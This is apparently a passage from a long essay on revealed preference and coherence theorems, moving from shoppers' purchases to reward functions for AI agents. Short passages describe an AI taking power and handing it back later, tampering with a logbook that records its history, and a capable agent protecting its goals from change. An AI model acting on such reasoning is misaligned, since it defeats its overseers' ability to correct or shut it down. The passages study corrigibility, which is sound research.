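Economists who study shopping assume that a shopper's preferences rank bundles of goods (so much tea, so much coffee), and that a bundle is the same outcome on any date and whatever else the shopper could have bought. Maurice's preferences formed a cycle under this same strict rule. With one further assumption about the utility function, two receipts can be enough to refute the claim that a shopper maximizes utility.

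### What a purchase reveals

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced this approach, called revealed preference, in 1938. If a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for x over y. If y would have cost less, the revealed preference is strict.

These definitions don't yet rule anything out. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that any list of purchases fits a shopper who is indifferent among all bundles.

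Economists exclude this shopper by assuming local non-satiation, which means that arbitrarily close to every bundle there is another that the shopper prefers. A shopper who always wants more tea satisfies this condition. The assumption also explains why choosing x over a cheaper bundle y reveals a strict preference for x. If the shopper liked y at least as much as x, some bundle very close to y would be better than both and still affordable, so a utility maximizer wouldn't have bought x.

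Here is the smallest possible violation:

| Week | Tea, per kilo | Coffee, per kilo | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 2 kilos of tea | $4 | $2 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 kilos of coffee | $4 | $2 |

The shopper buys each drink only when it is expensive. The first purchase requires u(2 kilos of tea) > u(2 kilos of coffee), and the second requires the reverse, so no locally non-satiated utility function over bundles satisfies both.

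### Afriat's theorem

Cycles can also involve many purchases. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any chain of purchases in which each reveals a preference for its own bundle over the next, and the last reveals a strict preference for its bundle over the first. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of prices and purchases fits some locally non-satiated utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP. Violations of GARP are therefore the only data of this kind that the claim rules out.

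The proof looks for two numbers for each purchase t: a utility uₜ for the bundle, and a positive number λₜ, roughly the utility of one more dollar at that moment. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ · (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at the prices of t).

For the tea and coffee example above, this gives u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

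Now suppose the shopper instead buys 4 kilos of coffee in week 1 and 4 kilos of tea in week 2. Each purchase costs $4, and the other one would have cost $8. Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and Afriat's construction then gives a utility function for all bundles:

U = the smaller of (2·tea + coffee − 4) and (tea + 2·coffee − 4).

It assigns 0 to both purchases and at most 0 to anything else the shopper could have afforded in either week. This construction can fail, unlike Shah's for the twitching robot.

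U is also continuous, strictly increasing in both goods and concave, which means roughly that a mixture of bundles has at least the average utility of the bundles mixed. Afriat showed that such a function exists whenever the data satisfy GARP. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, concludes that maximizing a concave utility has the same empirical content as the seemingly much weaker hypothesis of maximizing a locally non-satiated one. The extra properties could rule out more data only if there were infinitely many purchases.

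Other assumptions exclude a great deal. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a shopper pays $2 for a ticket that pays out if a fair coin lands heads, when tickets that pay the same amount on tails cost $1. One purchase can't violate GARP, so some increasing utility function fits, such as that of someone who values money much more after heads. But the same $2 would have bought two tails tickets, which offer the same chance of twice the payout. If we require the shopper to prefer larger payouts at the same odds, this purchase refutes the claim that the shopper maximizes utility.

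### Tastes that depend on the date

Suppose the shopper's tastes change from week to week. The utility function is 3·tea + coffee in week 1 and tea + 3·coffee in week 2. In week 1 the shopper has $4, which buys either 2 kilos of tea, for a utility of 6, or 4 kilos of coffee, for a utility of 4. The same calculation for week 2 favours coffee. Utility rises with more of either good in both weeks, so the shopper satisfies non-satiation in each week, and the violation disappears.

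The cycle disappears because "2 kilos of tea in week 1" and "2 kilos of tea in week 2" are now different outcomes. With one purchase per week, no shopper can fail this version of the test, since a single purchase can't form a cycle. Including the date in the outcome has the same effect as including the rejected holiday did for Maurice.

The shopper's tastes may have changed, or the shopper may have had a cupboard full of coffee in week 1. We could allow for the cupboard by including its contents in the bundle, but then we would have to record them. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) describes a result by the economist Hal Varian that if all the prices or all the quantities of even one good are missing, we can always fill in the gaps so that the purchases pass the test.

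Economists have also tested a stricter assumption, that different people share one utility function. Crawford and De Rock report that a 1995 test on American survey data rejected it. They point out a similar problem with households, whose purchases are the usual data for these tests. Even if each member of a couple maximizes their own utility function, their joint purchases may form a cycle, depending on how they settle disagreements. A household can therefore fail the test even if everyone in it has consistent preferences.

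### How bad is a violation?

Real purchases often violate GARP, so economists want to know whether a violation is large or trivial. In 1973 Afriat proposed an efficiency index, which is probably still the most common measure of this. We choose a fraction e and count a purchase as revealing a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent. Lowering e first discards comparisons with bundles that would have cost nearly as much as the shopper spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e for which the remaining comparisons contain no forbidden cycle.

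In the tea and coffee example, each rejected bundle cost $2, half of what the shopper spent, so the index is 0.5. If each had cost $3.90, the index would have been 0.975, and we might attribute the violation to carelessness.

In 2011, Echenique and two colleagues proposed another measure, which treats the cycle as a money pump. It adds up how much more the shopper spent at each step than the next bundle in the cycle would have cost, then divides by total spending. Here that is ($2 + $2)/$8, also one half.

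### How easily could a random shopper pass?

Passing the test is weak evidence that a shopper maximizes utility if shoppers who choose at random would usually pass with the same prices and budgets. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, therefore compared real shoppers with imaginary ones who spend their whole budget at random, an alternative to rational choice that the economist Gary Becker had considered in 1962.

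In the two weeks above, a random shopper has $4 to spend each week. In week 1 the shopper buys between 0 and 2 kilos of tea, with every amount equally likely, and spends the rest on coffee. In week 2 the shopper independently chooses an amount of coffee in the same way and spends the rest on tea. The shopper violates GARP exactly when they buy more than 4/3 kilos of tea in week 1 and more than 4/3 kilos of coffee in week 2. Each has probability 1/3, so the probability of a violation is 1/9 and the probability of passing is 8/9.

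More purchases make the test harder. Suppose the shopper faces each pair of prices in five different weeks. A violation now requires at least one week with too much tea among the first five and at least one with too much coffee among the others, which has probability

(1 − (2/3)⁵)² ≈ 0.75.

Only a quarter of shoppers who choose at random pass the test. But extra weeks make it harder to pass only if the budgets cross. If prices stay the same and the shopper has more money each week, no pattern of spending can produce a violation, because the bundles bought in richer weeks were unaffordable in poorer ones.

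Allowing small violations makes a test weaker. If we accept an efficiency index as low as 0.9 in the two-week example, the probability that a random shopper fails drops from 1/9 to about 1/14.

Uniformly random spending is a crude model of irrationality, and there is no agreed alternative. James Andreoni and colleagues suggested drawing the imaginary purchases from those that real people made, which gives a more realistic comparison. They also proposed measuring how much the budgets of a shopper who passed would have to change to produce a violation. If a small change is enough, the test was sensitive. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) shift the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that a consumer behaves randomly. They conclude that the consumer approximately maximizes utility only if the data provide evidence against that hypothesis.

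Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, ask how many purchases are enough to detect, with a given probability, any shopper who departs from utility maximization by more than a given amount, whatever form the departure takes. They assume that prices and incomes vary at random and that purchases change in response no faster than a known rate. Leaving aside logarithmic terms, halving the departure to be detected multiplies the number of purchases they derive as sufficient by about 32 with two goods and about 8,000 with ten. They present this mainly as a proof that such guarantees exist, because the maximum rate of change is hard to know in practice.

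### Hit rate minus area

The economist Reinhard Selten combined the two considerations in a single score. In Selten's *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, the score of a theory is

m = r − a,

where r is the hit rate, the share of observations that the theory predicts correctly, and a is the area, the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. A theory that allows everything has r = 1 and a = 1, so it scores 0. For a revealed-preference test, r is the share of shoppers who pass, and we can estimate a by the share of random shoppers who pass.

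If 95% of real shoppers pass the two-week test, the score is 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06, barely above zero. If only 80% pass the ten-week test, the score is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. The lower pass rate is much better evidence for utility maximization, because almost any data would pass the two-week test.

In *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2011), Beatty and Crawford applied Selten's score to a large, nationally representative panel survey of Spanish consumers. They concluded that taking the test's difficulty into account can radically change our view of how well economic theory performs. Crawford and De Rock explain that the pass rate can mislead because, if most of the purchases a household could possibly make are consistent with the theory, the household could hardly have done anything else.

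Selten derived his formula, which subtracts the area, from a set of axioms, and other axioms would give other formulas. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, instead measures how much a theory shortens a description of the data, which makes the interpretation of utility as compression measurable. Cueva applied both scores to choices in a prisoner's dilemma experiment. Among the theories that only allow some choices and forbid others, the best had a positive Selten score, but encoding the choices with that theory took more space than encoding them without any theory. Versions that assigned probabilities to the choices did shorten the description.

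### How restrictive is a formula?

Selten's area measures the share of possible results that a model allows, but ignores how far the other results lie from the allowed ones. *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, by Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, illustrates the problem with two models of an experiment that has two conditions and an outcome between 0 and 1 in each. One model requires the second outcome to be higher than the first. The other divides the square of possible results into small cells like a chessboard and allows only one colour. Both models allow half of the possible results, but the second barely constrains the data because every result lies close to an allowed cell.

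Fudenberg and colleagues therefore measure restrictiveness by how badly a model fits made-up data. They draw possible results at random, fit the model to each one as closely as possible, and divide the model's average distance from the results by that of a simple baseline, which here predicts 1/2 in both conditions. The ratio is about 0.118/0.383, or roughly 0.3, for the first model and about 0.02 for the chessboard.

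They also measure completeness, which is how much of the possible improvement over a baseline a model achieves in predicting real data. Their main application uses the sums of money that people considered as good as each of 25 two-prize lotteries. Completeness was 95% for cumulative prospect theory, in which people give distorted weights to probabilities, but only 27% for disappointment aversion, in which people dislike results worse than they expected.

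Prospect theory also fitted the made-up data better, so this result is less decisive than it looks. Fudenberg and colleagues had already limited the made-up data to valuations that lie between the two prizes and rise when a lottery gets unambiguously better. They conclude that the second condition accounts for much of what prospect theory rules out for two-prize lotteries. Disappointment aversion rules out considerably more, but the real data don't support its extra restrictions.

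The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to how many patterns of choice a theory can fit. Cueva compared expected utility with a rival theory that keeps utility linear in money but distorts the probabilities, giving each two parameters. When expected utility had generated the simulated data, two standard methods that penalize each parameter equally identified it only 48% of the time, because the rival was flexible enough to fit the noise. A method that penalizes theories for the range of data they could have fitted identified expected utility 99% of the time. That range also depends on the experiment. If the prizes hardly vary, for example, changing the curvature of the utility function barely changes the predictions, so even a flexible function can fit few patterns.

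So far the parameters could take whatever values fit best. But researchers usually have a fairly good idea of them in advance, and Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, counts this knowledge as part of the theory. Einsiedler drew parameter values from distributions based on earlier studies, without adjusting them to the new data. For valuations of two-prize lotteries, the formulas alone ruled out little conceivable behaviour, but adding the distributions ruled out most of the rest.

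With the values fixed in advance, expected utility kept 85% of the completeness it had when fitted to the data, prospect theory kept 66%, and disappointment aversion kept only 3%. Prospect theory was now about as restrictive as disappointment aversion but still predicted far better.

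## Utility over world-states and the behaviour it rules out

Economists can refute utility maximization partly because they treat 2 kilos of tea as the same outcome every week. We can make a similar assumption about an agent that acts over time by defining its utility function over world-states. A state then has the same utility however the agent reached it.

### What the utility function leaves out

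In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) turn this idea into an axiom they call path-obliviousness. It implies that an agent is indifferent between any two histories that share a starting state and an ending state. Chess and freestyle swimming fit the axiom because only the result counts, while gymnastics and diving don't because the judges score the whole performance.

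Together with von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, path-obliviousness implies that a history running from state s to state s′ has utility

u = φ(s′) − φ(s),

where φ assigns one number to each state. (The proof assumes that the agent could reach every state from some single starting state.) The agent can't change where it starts, so all it can do is try to end up in a state with a high φ.

Shah's recipe for the twitching robot no longer works because the formula doesn't include actions. The recipe rewards the agent for taking whatever action the policy prescribes, as do similar recipes by Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh and in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024). If a robot's policy is to go from A to B and from B to C, the recipe can reward moving from A to B and penalize staying in B. A utility function over the state reached must give both actions the same utility, since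 the robot ends up in B either way.

### Twenty-seven policies

Suppose the world has three states, A, B and C. In each state the agent can stay or move to either of the others, and its choice depends only on the current state. With three options in each of three states, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies.

Now suppose the agent cares only about the state in which it finally comes to rest. It ranks the three states without ties, and it considers never coming to rest worse than resting in the best state. It has unlimited time, so the length of its route does not matter. A policy is optimal if it leads to the best state from every starting point.

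If A is the best state, an optimal policy must stay in A and must leave B and C. That leaves four combinations, but in one of them the agent moves from B to C and from C to B for ever. The other three are optimal:

- from B to A, and from C to A;
- from B to A, and from C to B;
- from B to C, and from C to A.

The same holds if B or C is best, so 9 of the 27 policies are optimal for some ranking.

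We can count the policies that can be optimal, for any number of states, by drawing an arrow from each state to the one the policy chooses next. In an optimal policy, the arrows form a tree in which every branch leads to the best state. Leinster (2019), in *The probability that an operator is nilpotent*, explains that there are Nᴺ⁻¹ such trees on N states. There are Nᴺ possible policies, so 1/N of them can be optimal. The claim that an agent maximizes a utility function of this kind therefore rules out 90% of policies with ten states and 99.9% with a thousand.

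In the three-state world it rules out these 18:

| Behaviour | Policies | Example | Why no ranking fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays wherever it is | 1 | Stay in A, B and C | All three states would have to be best |
| Has two resting places | 6 | Stay in A and B, go from C to A | A and B would both have to be best |
| Rests in one state but swaps between the others | 3 | Stay in A, go from B to C and from C to B | Staying in A makes A best, but the agent never goes there from B or C |
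| Always ends up swapping between two states | 6 | Go from A to B, from B to A and from C to A | The agent never rests |
| Goes round all three states | 2 | Go from A to B, from B to C and from C to A | The agent never rests |

The requirement that a policy be optimal from every start accounts for much of the behaviour ruled out. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a two-state example in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, so no reward can make one better than the other. If we judge our 27 policies only by what happens when the agent starts in A, 17 of them fit some ranking. Nine of those stay in A, so what they would do in B or C no longer matters.

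Detours become suboptimal if the agent earns a reward at every step for the state it occupies, and later rewards count for less. Let the rewards be 3 in A, 2 in B and 1 in C, and let each step's reward count for 90% as much as the one before. Staying in A forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. An agent in C that goes straight to A gets 1 + 0.9·30 = 28, while one that goes through B gets 1 + 0.9·2 + 0.81·30 = 27.1. The only optimal policy is to go straight to the best state from every state. There is one such policy for each state that could be best, so only 3 of the 27 policies remain.

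Other assumptions rule out fewer policies. If we again assume that only the resting place matters, but allow two states to tie for best, the six policies with two resting places also become optimal, for a total of 15. If the agent is indifferent about everything, including whether it ever settles, all 27 are optimal. Defining utility over histories also rules out none of them, because Shah's recipe then works again.

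### Which of these agents could lose money?

An agent that goes from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A behaves like Yudkowsky's pizza diner. If each move costs a cent, every round leaves it in the same place and three cents poorer. (Strictly, having less money is a different state, so we also have to assume that the agent prefers to have more.)

Eleven of the 18 excluded policies would go on paying like this forever from at least one starting point. The other seven always stop moving eventually, so nobody could drain them by charging for moves. The agent that stays wherever it is never pays anything. No strict ranking fits it, because it turns down B when in A and A when in B. We might describe such an agent as unable to compare the states, which would violate completeness, or as content with whatever it has. The restriction to states therefore excludes more than wasteful behaviour,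 so an argument that capable agents avoid waste doesn't by itself show that they will satisfy the restriction.

### Consistent values for intermediate states

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, looked for a way to test whether an agent is pursuing some final state without knowing which one. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) introduces the idea with a game in which a player starts with a whole number between 0 and 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn, the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, or use a rule that halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. A move that would take the number out of range does nothing. Each number has a points value, but only the final number's points count.

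To play well, it helps to have a table of values, which lists the best final score still achievable from each number at each turn. The four moves available at 23 lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the table must satisfy

V(23, turn 5) = the largest of V(23, turn 6), V(25, turn 6), V(22, turn 6) and V(70, turn 6).

These are called Bellman equations. If the four values on the right are 40, 55, 30 and 60, the value on the left must be 60, the largest of them. A table with 75 there is wrong whatever the final scores are. The scores are used only at the end of the game, and the equations for all earlier turns are the same for every goal.

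Wentworth concludes that a system whose values break these equations doesn't maximize any utility function over final states. This is slightly too strong as a claim about behaviour. Adding 10 to every value for turn 5 breaks the equations but doesn't change which move looks best on any turn. Wentworth next asks whether an agent's choices fit any consistent table, which tells us more about behaviour.

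Suppose an agent with a cookie always swaps it for a carrot when it could keep the cookie. With a carrot, it takes a pizza, and with a pizza, it takes a cookie. If each choice reveals a strict preference, the values at the next step must satisfy

V(carrot) > V(cookie), V(pizza) > V(carrot) and V(cookie) > V(pizza),

which is impossible. But the agent might be indifferent. Wentworth considers two ways to handle this. We can require the agent to choose at random whenever two options tie, so that a fixed choice always reveals a strict preference. This is a demanding rule, since an indifferent agent that always took the first option on the list would break it. Or we can let the agent choose as it likes between tied options, in which case the cookie, the carrot and the pizza must all have the same value. Other things may still differ in value, but if enough cycles overlap, everything has to be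 equal.

Wentworth's follow-up, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), makes the second approach exact. It assumes that actions have deterministic results, that the agent sees the complete state, and that only the state at a fixed final time has value. If the agent ends up in A from one starting point and in B from another, though it could have reached either from both, its policy can be optimal only if A and B are equally good. A further conflict between B and C makes all three equal. The theorem shows that if such conflicts link all the final states, the policy is optimal only under total indifference, and that otherwise it is also optimal under some other preferences. The main example is an agent that could go anywhere but always stays put. The proof doesn't involve trades or money pumps. Wentworth expects the result to extend to agents that are only nearly optimal, in which case a conflict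 would show that two final states are close in value. But the proof fails completely if the agent is uncertain about the current state.

Both posts assume there are no rewards along the way. If we can choose those rewards freely, Shah's recipe works again. Wentworth compares this to electric fields. We can produce any field by choosing the right arrangement of charges, but only certain fields are possible in a region without charges. In this view, coherence restricts agents that plan for a distant result, while short-term payoffs could explain even the behaviour of a rock.

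How much a utility function over world-states restricts an agent's behaviour depends on the world the agent acts in. Suppose the agent in the three-state world has ten moves, and its policy can depend on the time as well as the state. On the last move it must go straight to the best state, and only 3 of the 27 possible rules for that move do this. On the first nine moves it can do anything, because every state is always one move away. So one ninth of all policies fit some strict ranking, however many moves there are. An observer who left before the last move would learn nothing about what the agent wanted. Earlier moves are informative only if they make some final states unreachable, as they can in the number game.

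A language model is an extreme case of a world in which actions close off options. A reader's comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* considers a model whose state is the text so far and whose actions each add a token (a word or part of one). The text only gets longer, so no state recurs, and each text can be reached in exactly one way. Every language model then counts as coherent. If a model always picks a single next token, we can score each finished text by subtracting a point for every token that differs from the one the model would have picked there. From any unfinished text, the model's own continuation loses no further points, so it is optimal. Each text fully records the actions that produced it, so a utility function over texts is as permissive as one over histories.

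### Do real states ever recur?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised the same difficulty about the real world in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a reply to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Shah. Ngo pointed out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern preferences at a single moment, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about what agents do over time. Ngo tried two definitions of coherent behaviour. In the first, the outcomes are complete histories of the universe, and no sequence of choices is incoherent. In the second, the outcomes are world-states with fixed values, and a coherent agent always picks the action with the highest expected sum of those values from then on.

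Ngo's example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley and a third $50 to return to San Francisco. The trip looks incoherent if the traveller has preferences over states and could have stayed put each time, but if the preferences are over histories, the traveller may just like round trips.

But the traveller never returns to exactly the same state. By the end of the trip, they are older, have new memories and may be sunburned, and the sun has moved. If "San Francisco before the trip" and "San Francisco after it" are different states, the choices don't form a cycle. We usually ignore such details. When somebody refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we consider them inconsistent, even though they now remember refusing. But no axiom prevents an agent from caring enormously about that memory, or about exactly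 when some leaves rustled.

Suppose the state includes the time but no trace of the route. A single round trip then fits a traveller who most wants to be in San Jose at ten, in Berkeley at eleven and in San Francisco at noon. But imagine three copies of the traveller, one in each city at nine, any of whom could be in any of the three cities by ten. If each copy moves on to the next city in the circle, the one in San Francisco chooses San Jose over Berkeley, and the one in San Jose chooses Berkeley over San Jose. These choices conflict even when the state includes the time, because both copies are choosing where to be at ten. Including sunburn and memories weakens the restriction more, because they depend on the route. If every route leaves its own trace, only one route leads to each state, as with the language model.

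Ngo also noted that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, so the traveller could change their mind in each city. He set this problem aside because a very capable agent would have good reason to protect its utility function from changes. He thought it mattered more that the state-based definition rules out some reasonable and natural goals. Because of these problems, and because states never recur, he concluded that coherence could be informative only if we sorted outcomes by the features humans care about, which the usual theorems don't justify. He preferred to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to talk instead about "goal-directedness", which is openly subjective.

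Ngo later added a note at the top of the post saying that he stood by its general thrust but was no longer confident that the two definitions were useful, without explaining why in the note. One weakness of the state-based definition is that it adds up values over an endless future without discounting, so the totals can be infinite. Ngo acknowledged this in a footnote and assumed it wouldn't affect the argument. The definition also values every state rather than only the last one, and in the three-state world that choice determined whether there were 3 policies or 9.

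The objection about recurrence applies to anyone who takes a state to be a complete description of the universe, regardless of these details. The three-state world avoids it because we stipulated that "A" is the same state on every visit, much as economists stipulate that tea is the same good in every choice.

### Goals that a snapshot cannot express

A claim that rules out so much behaviour may well be false. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, the blogger DragonGod argues that humans and other animals don't maximize a single fixed utility function over states. The post's main evidence is that fear, play and friendship evolved because they helped animals reproduce, yet animals seem to value them for their own sake. This is weak evidence about the domain of their preferences, since a utility function over states could give a high value to having friends. DragonGod describes the view as low-confidence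 speculation and asks for experiments on whether AI systems become more coherent with longer training.

The things people say they want provide clearer evidence. Ngo imagines an author who hopes at least one person will read their book every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world can show whether the author succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may have disappeared or been forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end. Playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest wouldn't give them what they want.

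Promises and fair procedures have the same structure. Whether handing over $100 keeps a promise depends on what somebody said last month. Diamond's doctor wants to toss a coin to decide who gets the kidney, but after the operation, Ann's new kidney is the same whether or not there was a toss. Ngo thinks people who follow moral rules or try to act virtuously care about histories more than states, and that almost everyone does this to some extent.

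One could reply that the laws of physics are reversible, so the exact position of every particle today contains the whole past, including each promise and coin toss. Ngo answers that our expectations about advanced AI shouldn't depend on such fine detail. And if states include this detail, a utility function over states can fit any behaviour that one over histories can. We could include only selected records, such as a list of promises, but each record allows some of the excluded behaviour again.

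People may also want to build AI systems whose preferences aren't about states. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Shutting an agent down shortens its trajectory, so the agent would have no preference between being shut down early and running for longer. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent would maximize expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths, and argues that this would make it useful and still possible to shut down. A utility function over final states can't represent these preferences, because it ignores how long the agent took to reach a state and ranks every pair of outcomes, including pairs that Thornley wants the agent to leave unranked.

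## Utility over histories and the restriction to additive rewards

Whether an agent has kept a promise or played a song from beginning to end depends on what happens along the way, so an agent with such goals needs a utility function over histories. Without further limits, some such function fits any behaviour. AI researchers usually limit the function by assuming that the utility of a history is a sum of rewards, one for each step. How much behaviour this excludes depends on what information each reward can use.

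### Remaining in control and ending up in control

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides preferences into those about future states and all others. An agent with preferences about future states compares plans by how the world will be after it carries them out, typically long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens in the meantime.

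An AI system whose goal is that humans end up in control could take power now and hand it back later. This plan fails if the goal is that humans remain in control, even if it leads to the same final state. Byrnes wants AI systems to let people switch them off or change their goals, and suspects that this is incompatible with having preferences only about future states. Byrnes sketches a system that scores each plan on how many paperclips there will eventually be and on whether humans stay in control, then picks a plan that does well on both.

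### Logbooks and reversible physics

One commenter objected that states contain records of the past. If somebody writes down every event in a logbook as it happens, a preference about what the logbook will contain in 2050 is formally a preference about a future state, but it can stand in for almost any preference about what happens until then.

Byrnes replied with two extreme cases. If the system can tamper with the logbook, it will do so, because a false entry serves its goal as well as a true one. It then behaves like any other agent that cares only about the future. If nobody can tamper with the logbook, Byrnes finds it more helpful to say that the system has preferences over histories and that the logbook is an implementation detail. Real records fall between these two cases. The commenter thought the world contains too many records for anyone to falsify them all consistently and in secret.

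If physics is reversible, the same difficulty becomes more extreme, because the exact final state determines the whole past. Byrnes accepts that every ranking of histories is then equivalent to a ranking of exact final states, but considers this an irrelevant technicality, because a simple preference for telling the truth now would become an unfathomably complicated preference about the positions of atoms in 2050. He therefore claims only that there may be no utility function over final states that anybody could realistically define and that would keep humans in control throughout.

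This reply makes the distinction depend on how complicated a utility function may be.

### Sums of rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward after each step, and learns to make the total large. The usual total is

U = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The rewards are normally Markov, which means that each depends only on the latest step and not on anything before it.

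The reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected value of such a sum. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and colleagues work out exactly which preferences it fits. They consider preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, and assume von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms plus a fifth, temporal γ-indifference.

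Let t be a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let t·A be the lottery A with t added at the beginning of every history. The fifth axiom requires that each step t has a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B, the agent is indifferent between

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B, and
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A.

If we write this in utilities and rearrange it, we get

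u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)·(u(A) − u(B)).

So adding the same step before two possible futures may shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse their order.

The sum of rewards follows quickly. Let B be the empty history and give it a utility of 0. Then t·B is just the step t, and the equation becomes

u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)·u(A).

We can call u(t) the reward for t and apply the same formula to each later step. Conversely, any Markov reward produces preferences that satisfy all five axioms. The discount factor here can vary from step to step, and the usual formula is the special case where it is constant.

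Without the fifth axiom, we could still write every utility function over histories as a sum. If h is the history so far, we can set the reward for the next step to

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

the amount by which the step changes the utility of the history. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but each may depend on everything that came before. Additivity alone therefore has no empirical content. The restriction comes from requiring each reward to ignore earlier steps.

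This requirement can rule out a preference for keeping promises. Suppose an agent prefers giving $100 to Ann over giving it to Bob if it has promised the money to Ann, and prefers the reverse if it has promised the money to Bob. The two possible futures are the same in both cases, but the agent's ranking of them depends on the earlier promise. This violates the fifth axiom unless the agent's current observation includes what it promised.

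A practical reason to accept this restriction is that it leaves far fewer numbers to specify. With two possible observations and two actions, there are more than a million histories of ten steps, and an unrestricted utility function could assign a different number to each. A Markov reward needs only four numbers, one for each pair of observation and action.

### Left then right

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of a task that no Markov reward can express. In a version with two road junctions, a robot turns left or right at each, and it reaches the second whichever way it turns at the first. We want it to turn left once and right once, in either order.

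Let a_L and a_R be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and b_L and b_R the rewards at the second, after discounting. Then

U(left, right) + U(right, left) = a_L + b_R + a_R + b_L = U(left, left) + U(right, right).

Suppose "left, right" and "right, left" both have the highest utility, say 10. The utilities of the other two routes then add up to 20, and neither can be more than 10, so both are exactly 10. Any reward that makes the two routes we want optimal therefore also makes "left, left" optimal.

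In general, a Markov reward determines which actions are best in each state, and any combination of best actions is optimal. Each of the two junctions has three possible sets of best turns, so only 9 of the 15 non-empty sets of routes can be exactly the set of optimal routes.

The restriction on rankings is stronger. A utility function over histories allows all 24 strict rankings of the four routes. A Markov reward allows only 8, since it can only determine which turn is better at each junction and which junction matters more. With three junctions there are eight routes and 40,320 strict rankings, of which a Markov reward allows 96. (There are eight ways to choose the better turns, six ways to order the junctions by importance, and the most important junction may or may not outweigh the other two together.)

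However, we may not be able to observe the agent's whole ranking. As *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* points out, any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some Markov reward, so the restriction excludes none of the 27 policies in the three-state world.

To detect a violation, we need to see how the agent ranks several policies, or how its actions depend on the past. Suppose the robot sometimes turns left first and sometimes right, but always turns the opposite way at the second junction. Every Markov reward that makes both routes optimal also makes "left, left" optimal, so such a reward doesn't explain why the robot never takes that route. If we also assume that the robot chooses at random whenever actions tie, its behaviour refutes the claim that it maximizes a Markov reward.

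### How often a reward exists

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer who knows what task an agent should perform and wants a reward that expresses it. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of histories. They prove that for each kind, there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward can express. For example, no Markov reward can make an agent on a grid always move in the same direction while leaving it free to choose the direction. All four directions would have to be optimal in every square, so zigzagging would be optimal too.

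They also consider a looser standard that requires every acceptable policy to have a higher value than every unacceptable one, but doesn't require the acceptable policies to be equally good. This increases the number of expressible sets in the junction example from 9 to 13. A designer who wants to exclude only "right, right" can now reward left turns at both junctions. "Left, right" and "right, left" still can't both have a total reward higher than the other two routes, because the two pairs of routes have the same combined reward.

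A computer can check efficiently whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy is expected to earn it, with later occasions discounted. The designer's requirements are therefore linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, and linear programming, a standard method, either finds rewards that satisfy them or shows that none exist.

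Abel and colleagues used this method to test 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each of many conditions. The environments were small, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some of the sets couldn't be expressed by any reward. More sets could be expressed under the looser standard, and fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The junction example suggests why those differences matter, since policies that differ in several states can be combined in more ways, and a reward that makes the policies optimal makes the combinations optimal too. The researchers warn that these trends may be specific to their environments. Random sets of policies also aren't a sample of the tasks people want AI systems to do, so the results don't show how often a designer would have this problem.

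### Fairness, risk and keeping options open

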